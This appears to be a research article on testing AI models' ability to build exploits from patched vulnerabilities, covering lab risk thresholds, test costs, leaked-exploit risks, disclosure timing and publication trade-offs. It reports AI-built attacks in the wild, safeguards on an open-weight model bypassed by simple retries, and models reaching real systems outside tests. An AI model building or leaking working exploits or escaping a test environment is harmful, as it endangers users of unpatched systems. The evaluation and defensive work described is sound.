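AI companies publish thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level.

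A test on patched bugs can answer only part of the zero-day version of the Critical threshold:

| Requirement | What a test on patched bugs can show |
|---|---|
| Unknown bugs | Almost nothing, unless the agent happens to use one |
| Working exploits | Direct evidence, if the evaluators require more than a crash |
| Every severity | Only the types of bug in the set |
| Many well-defended systems | Only the systems in the test, and only with their defences on |
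| No human help | Direct evidence, if people only give the first instruction |

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November, but the model's 948 Linux exploits could not have justified that rating by themselves. A bug that a model reproduces is normally one that somebody else has already found. The exploits are also evidence about only one system. There are a great many of them, but they don't show what the model can do against Windows or Chrome. They would have been a very good reason to test it on unknown bugs in several systems.

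The High threshold is easier to test for with patched bugs, because attackers do a lot of harm with n-days and a shortage of skilled exploit developers has limited them. A high score shows that a model can relieve that shortage, but it doesn't show that the model can run a whole attack.

Cheng and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted access to it. No public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure that ability at the time, so Anthropic judged the model by having it search for zero-days and exploit them. Two benchmarks that could measure it, ExploitBench and *ExploitGym*, came out in the weeks after Anthropic made its decision.

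One hacking threshold in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is whether a model could make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Patched bugs suit that question better, since evaluators can give the same bug to a model and a human expert and compare the costs. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, but comparable figures for humans are mostly missing. Carlini and colleagues report that professional testers estimated that exploits the model wrote in hours would take weeks, but nobody timed the testers doing the work.

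## Cost and safety of testing on patched bugs

AI companies release new models every few months, so a test that informs their risk thresholds has to be cheap and safe enough to run each time. Tests on patched bugs cost less than searches for unknown ones, mainly because the evaluators already know the answer.

Vendors also publish new fixes every month, so evaluators can assemble a new set of bugs that no existing model has read about. They can then rule out most false successes automatically by running each exploit on the patched copy. Unknown bugs have no patched copy, so Wang and colleagues had to pick out their zero-days by hand. Someone also has to report each newly found bug to the vendor. OpenAI, for example, sent Mozilla suggested fixes for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had found, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox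 Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

The main practical difficulty is getting old software to run. Pu and colleagues had to leave out about one in seven of their Linux bugs, partly because some old kernels would not build or start. Xiao and colleagues had to prepare test machines and decompiled code for Windows. Evaluators can reuse much of this work for the next set of bugs, and agents such as those in CVE-GENIE can do some of it.

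Routers, phones and medical devices are harder to test because evaluators need either the hardware or software that emulates it, so published tests mostly cover browsers, servers and Linux, although Xiao and colleagues write that n-days have done most of their harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch.

### What the published costs include

| Test | Result | Total model fees | Fees per success |
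|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, 100 Linux bugs | 56 crashes | About $400 | About $7 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 21 Windows bugs | 18 crashes | $2,200 | About $120 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 21 Windows bugs | 8 privilege escalations | $15,700 | About $2,000 |
| Hacktron, Discord | 1 exploit | $2,283 | $2,283 |
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | Attacks on 6 versions | Over $100,000 | Over $16,000, or about $1,000 without the preparation |
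| Ament and colleagues, Chrome | None | About $100,000 | – |

On Windows, a privilege escalation cost about 16 times as much as a crash. If the $15,700 covers all three of Mythos Preview's attempts at each of the 21 bugs, an attempt cost about $250, which a small research group could easily afford.

These figures cover only the fees for using the models, not wages, test machines or the time people spent checking results. Hacktron reported that a researcher spent about 20 hours on the Discord exploit. At $100 an hour, that would nearly double the cost, to about $4,300. The Windows study probably needed far more staff time, since specialists had to build the test first.

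A careful comparison of models can also cost much more than an attack, since an attacker would stop after the first working script. Xiao and colleagues give no dollar figure for Firefox, only a limit of three million tokens per attempt. At that limit, three attempts to produce a crash from each of the 18 bugs would use at most 162 million tokens per model. They also ran three models 50 times on every bug. If the same limit applied, those runs could have used up to 8.1 billion tokens in total.

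Costs also vary widely between models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports costs for other kinds of hacking task, measured by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In one comparison, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6. In another, Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. Each comparison covers only tasks that both models solved reliably. On harder tasks the cheaper model may need many more attempts or never succeed, so the saving on exploit tests could be much smaller.

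### The safety argument

Building an exploit for a patched bug seems fairly safe because the vendor already knows about the bug. The evaluators have nothing to report, and users can protect themselves by installing the update. Attackers can read the same patch, so the exploit gives them only what they could have built themselves.

Testing an AI on a patched bug can produce an exploit that did not exist before, even though the bug was already public. Attackers may not be able to write one, or may never have bothered. Public bugs often have no public exploit, as Anyday Security found with most of the bugs that GLM-5.3 had exploited.

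Even when a bug is already patched, evaluators may find something worth reporting to the vendor. Mythos Preview gained full privileges through a Windows bug that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely", and administrators who had put off the update because of that rating would want to know.

The harm a leaked exploit could do depends on how many devices still have the bug and how easily attackers could get an equally good exploit elsewhere.

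### Google's evidence from real attacks

Criminals use exploits built from patches. The main evidence is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. It describes the tool mentioned earlier, which Google calls exploit_agent, that turned fixes for web applications into attacks. Riley reports that two months earlier, Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack system in use. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe the exploit_agent attack was the first that AI ran from start to finish. They attribute it to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but they have not named a group or a state.

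Google's researchers found victims' data on the same server, which suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The operator had therefore broken into at least one system, but it isn't clear how often the AI-built exploits were responsible. The server also held password-guessing scripts, which would have given the operator another way in. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not say how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Google also said that some AI-generated exploits failed and that autonomous tools often leave traces that defenders can recognise.

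In late August, attackers were already using two flaws in the servers of PaperCut, a print management software company, as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits, according to Riley. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on AI-built exploits hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers gained control of the network's administrator account within minutes.

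Many attempts to rebuild exploits from patches still fail. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. People who publish such code may never have tested it, whereas an evaluator counts an exploit as successful only after it passes a check.

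Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to point language models at n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to examine. Attackers still use zero-days, though. Google counted 22 under attack in August, compared with 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

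The November cases show that criminals want n-day exploits and can use them within days, so evaluators should not treat a leaked one as harmless. The cases all involve websites and servers, where an exploit can be quite short, so they are not evidence that criminals use AI to build browser or kernel exploits from patches.

### Devices that stay unpatched

The most common precaution is to wait. Xiao and colleagues used only Firefox fixes that had been in Mozilla's public code for at least 90 days, though they don't explain why they chose that number. Those 90 days start before users can install the fix. Three of the fixes shipped in Firefox 149 on 24 March, so users had had only 76 days to install them when the study came out on 8 June. The researchers gave no minimum wait for the Windows bugs, but those patches, from January and February, were more than three months old by then.

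76 days is enough for most Firefox users to get a patch, because the browser downloads updates automatically. But Ament and colleagues put the number of users at 200 million, so if 1% had not updated, a complete exploit would work against two million people.

Other devices can stay vulnerable for years. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which may have fixed maintenance dates or firmware that only the manufacturer can change. Epoch AI was especially worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months, according to KIberblick. Old browser code also remains in other products, as Hacktron found with Discord. A 90-day wait does little to protect any of them. Evaluators can check where else the vulnerable code is used before they choose a bug, but they are unlikely to find every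 copy.

Testers can also limit the damage from a leaked exploit by targeting only part of the real product. Anthropic's Firefox exploits attacked a standalone JavaScript engine, so they would have been of limited use to a thief. Epoch AI's web pages stole a file from a complete browser, which made them better evidence of hacking ability but much more dangerous if leaked.

### Fixes that have not shipped

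The argument that patched bugs are safer to test on mostly fails when a fix is public but not yet available to users. The vendor knows about the bug, but nobody can install the update, so an exploit threatens as many people as a zero-day would. The patch gap in open-source browsers includes this period, so a study of the gap cannot simply leave such fixes out.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by recreating the situation after the fix has shipped. They take an old version of the software and give the agent only what was public when that version came out. Ament and colleagues built an offline environment to restrict the agent this way, and Mozilla had replaced all six Firefox versions before the team published its results.

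A test on the current version of the software would be easier to set up, but it would produce an exploit that attackers could use immediately. There is little reason to take that risk if testing on a version from a month earlier can measure the same ability. The model must not have seen the fixes in training, though, so testing on patched bugs works best soon after a model's release.

### When the agent uses an unknown bug

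Evaluators can also obtain a zero-day unintentionally, as Epoch AI did when GLM-5.3 used an unpublished Firefox flaw. They have the same duty to disclose it as anyone else who finds one. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Epoch AI published its full report two days later, according to KIberblick.

Two days is much shorter than Anthropic's 90, and many people would not yet have restarted their browsers to install the update. The summary that Ament and colleagues published contains no exploit code and does not identify the flaw, but readers could learn from it that one of the fixes in version 159 closed a reliable way around Firefox's protections. An attacker could compare that version with the previous one to look for the fix. Waiting a few weeks would have given users more time to update, but the early warning may have persuaded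 some of them to do so.

Evaluators who expect only known bugs can easily miss an unknown one. In Anthropic's Windows test, for example, the AI judge was told to reject any exploit that used a bug other than the one being tested. Rejected exploits count as failures in the scoring, but they are the ones that most need a second check for safety, because they may use bugs that nobody has reported.

With little effort, evaluators can run every successful exploit on the newest release of the software. If an exploit still works there, it uses a flaw that hasn't been fixed, and the evaluators should restrict access to the exploit, tell the vendor and keep the details private until a fix ships. An exploit that fails on the new release may still use an unknown bug, because ordinary changes to a program can also break an exploit. Agents may also mention a flaw in their notes without using it, so someone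 has to search the failed runs as well.

### Exploits left in logs

An agent's transcript normally contains the exploit it wrote, earlier versions of it and an explanation of how they work. OpenAI's Linux test produced 948 working exploits for privilege escalation, and anyone who stole the results would not have to repeat any of the work.

If evaluators delete the exploits, they cannot recheck a disputed result or test whether a later defence would have stopped those exploits. They can instead encrypt the files, limit who can open them and keep them off machines connected to the internet.

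Evaluators may not control every copy of the attack code. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through outside companies' services, so the attack code, including the part that used the unpublished Firefox flaw, passed through those companies' servers. An evaluator with enough computing power could avoid this by running an open-weight model privately. With a closed model, evaluators would instead need an agreement with the developer about who can read the transcripts and how long the company keeps them.

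Testers also need to keep the agent inside the test environment. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents no internet access in either the Firefox or the Windows tests. Isolation matters even when the assigned bug is old, because AI models in other hacking tests reached real systems outside the test during 2026.

### How much to publish

Evaluators differ in what they publish. Xiao and colleagues published no exploit code and did not give the identifying numbers of the bugs they tested. Lee and Brumley put ExploitBench's code online, along with transcripts from the publicly available models. Ament and colleagues published success rates, costs and advice to vendors in their summary, but no attack code.

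One reason to publish is that defenders can act on the results. Ament and colleagues advise vendors to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to move them from test versions into the main release more quickly. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting important components in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory errors, and adding defences that block whole classes of exploit. These measures cost money or slow development. A vendor is more likely to accept that after seeing its own product exploited for $1,000 than after reading a general warning.

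Outsiders also need details to check a result. Fang and colleagues released neither code nor outputs in 2024, so nobody could tell whether GPT-4 had looked up its exploits. Anthropic's Windows study has a smaller gap in that it doesn't list the eight bugs Mythos Preview exploited. Independent checks are especially valuable when the evaluator has a commercial interest in the result.

A list of those eight bugs would help attackers somewhat by lowering the cost per exploit from $2,000 to about $750. Three attempts at each bug, at $250 per attempt, would cost about $6,000 in total. The attackers would still need a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and the exploits would work only on machines that lacked updates from early 2026. The list therefore becomes safer to publish as more machines update.

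The instructions and tools that help an agent build exploits stay useful longer than the exploits themselves. An exploit for Firefox 156 stops working as people update, but a good set-up may also work on next month's fixes. An attacker with Epoch AI's complete set-up might avoid much of the cost of Epoch's Firefox research. However, other evaluators need the same set-up to repeat the experiment.

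Keeping the test setup private may not delay attackers for long. The operator of exploit_agent already had a system for turning patches into attacks, and a Windows researcher has described similar tools on a public blog. In the PaperCut case, researchers got working exploits from language models in a day. Safeguards on open-weight models don't add much of a delay either. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute found them largely ineffective, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro would carry out tasks it had refused if the testers tried again.

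These cases weaken the argument for secrecy most where attackers already have the skill. They are less relevant to browser exploit chains, which take more work than attacks on web applications. A complete set-up for building such a chain could save even a capable group weeks, and someone with little experience might not be able to build one without it.

Evaluators can publish part of the material and share the rest privately. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes of their withheld exploits, but nobody can use a hash to check whether an exploit works. Lee and Brumley published transcripts only from public models, which limits the added risk because an attacker could obtain similar transcripts by paying for the runs.

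For a new result on browsers or kernels, a reasonable compromise would be for the evaluators to publish the successes, failures, costs and which defences were active immediately. They could publish the list of bugs once most users have updated, and give the exploits and the agent's set-up to the vendor and to a second group that reruns the test. Defenders would get the warning and an independent check, but everyone else would have to trust the second group's account.
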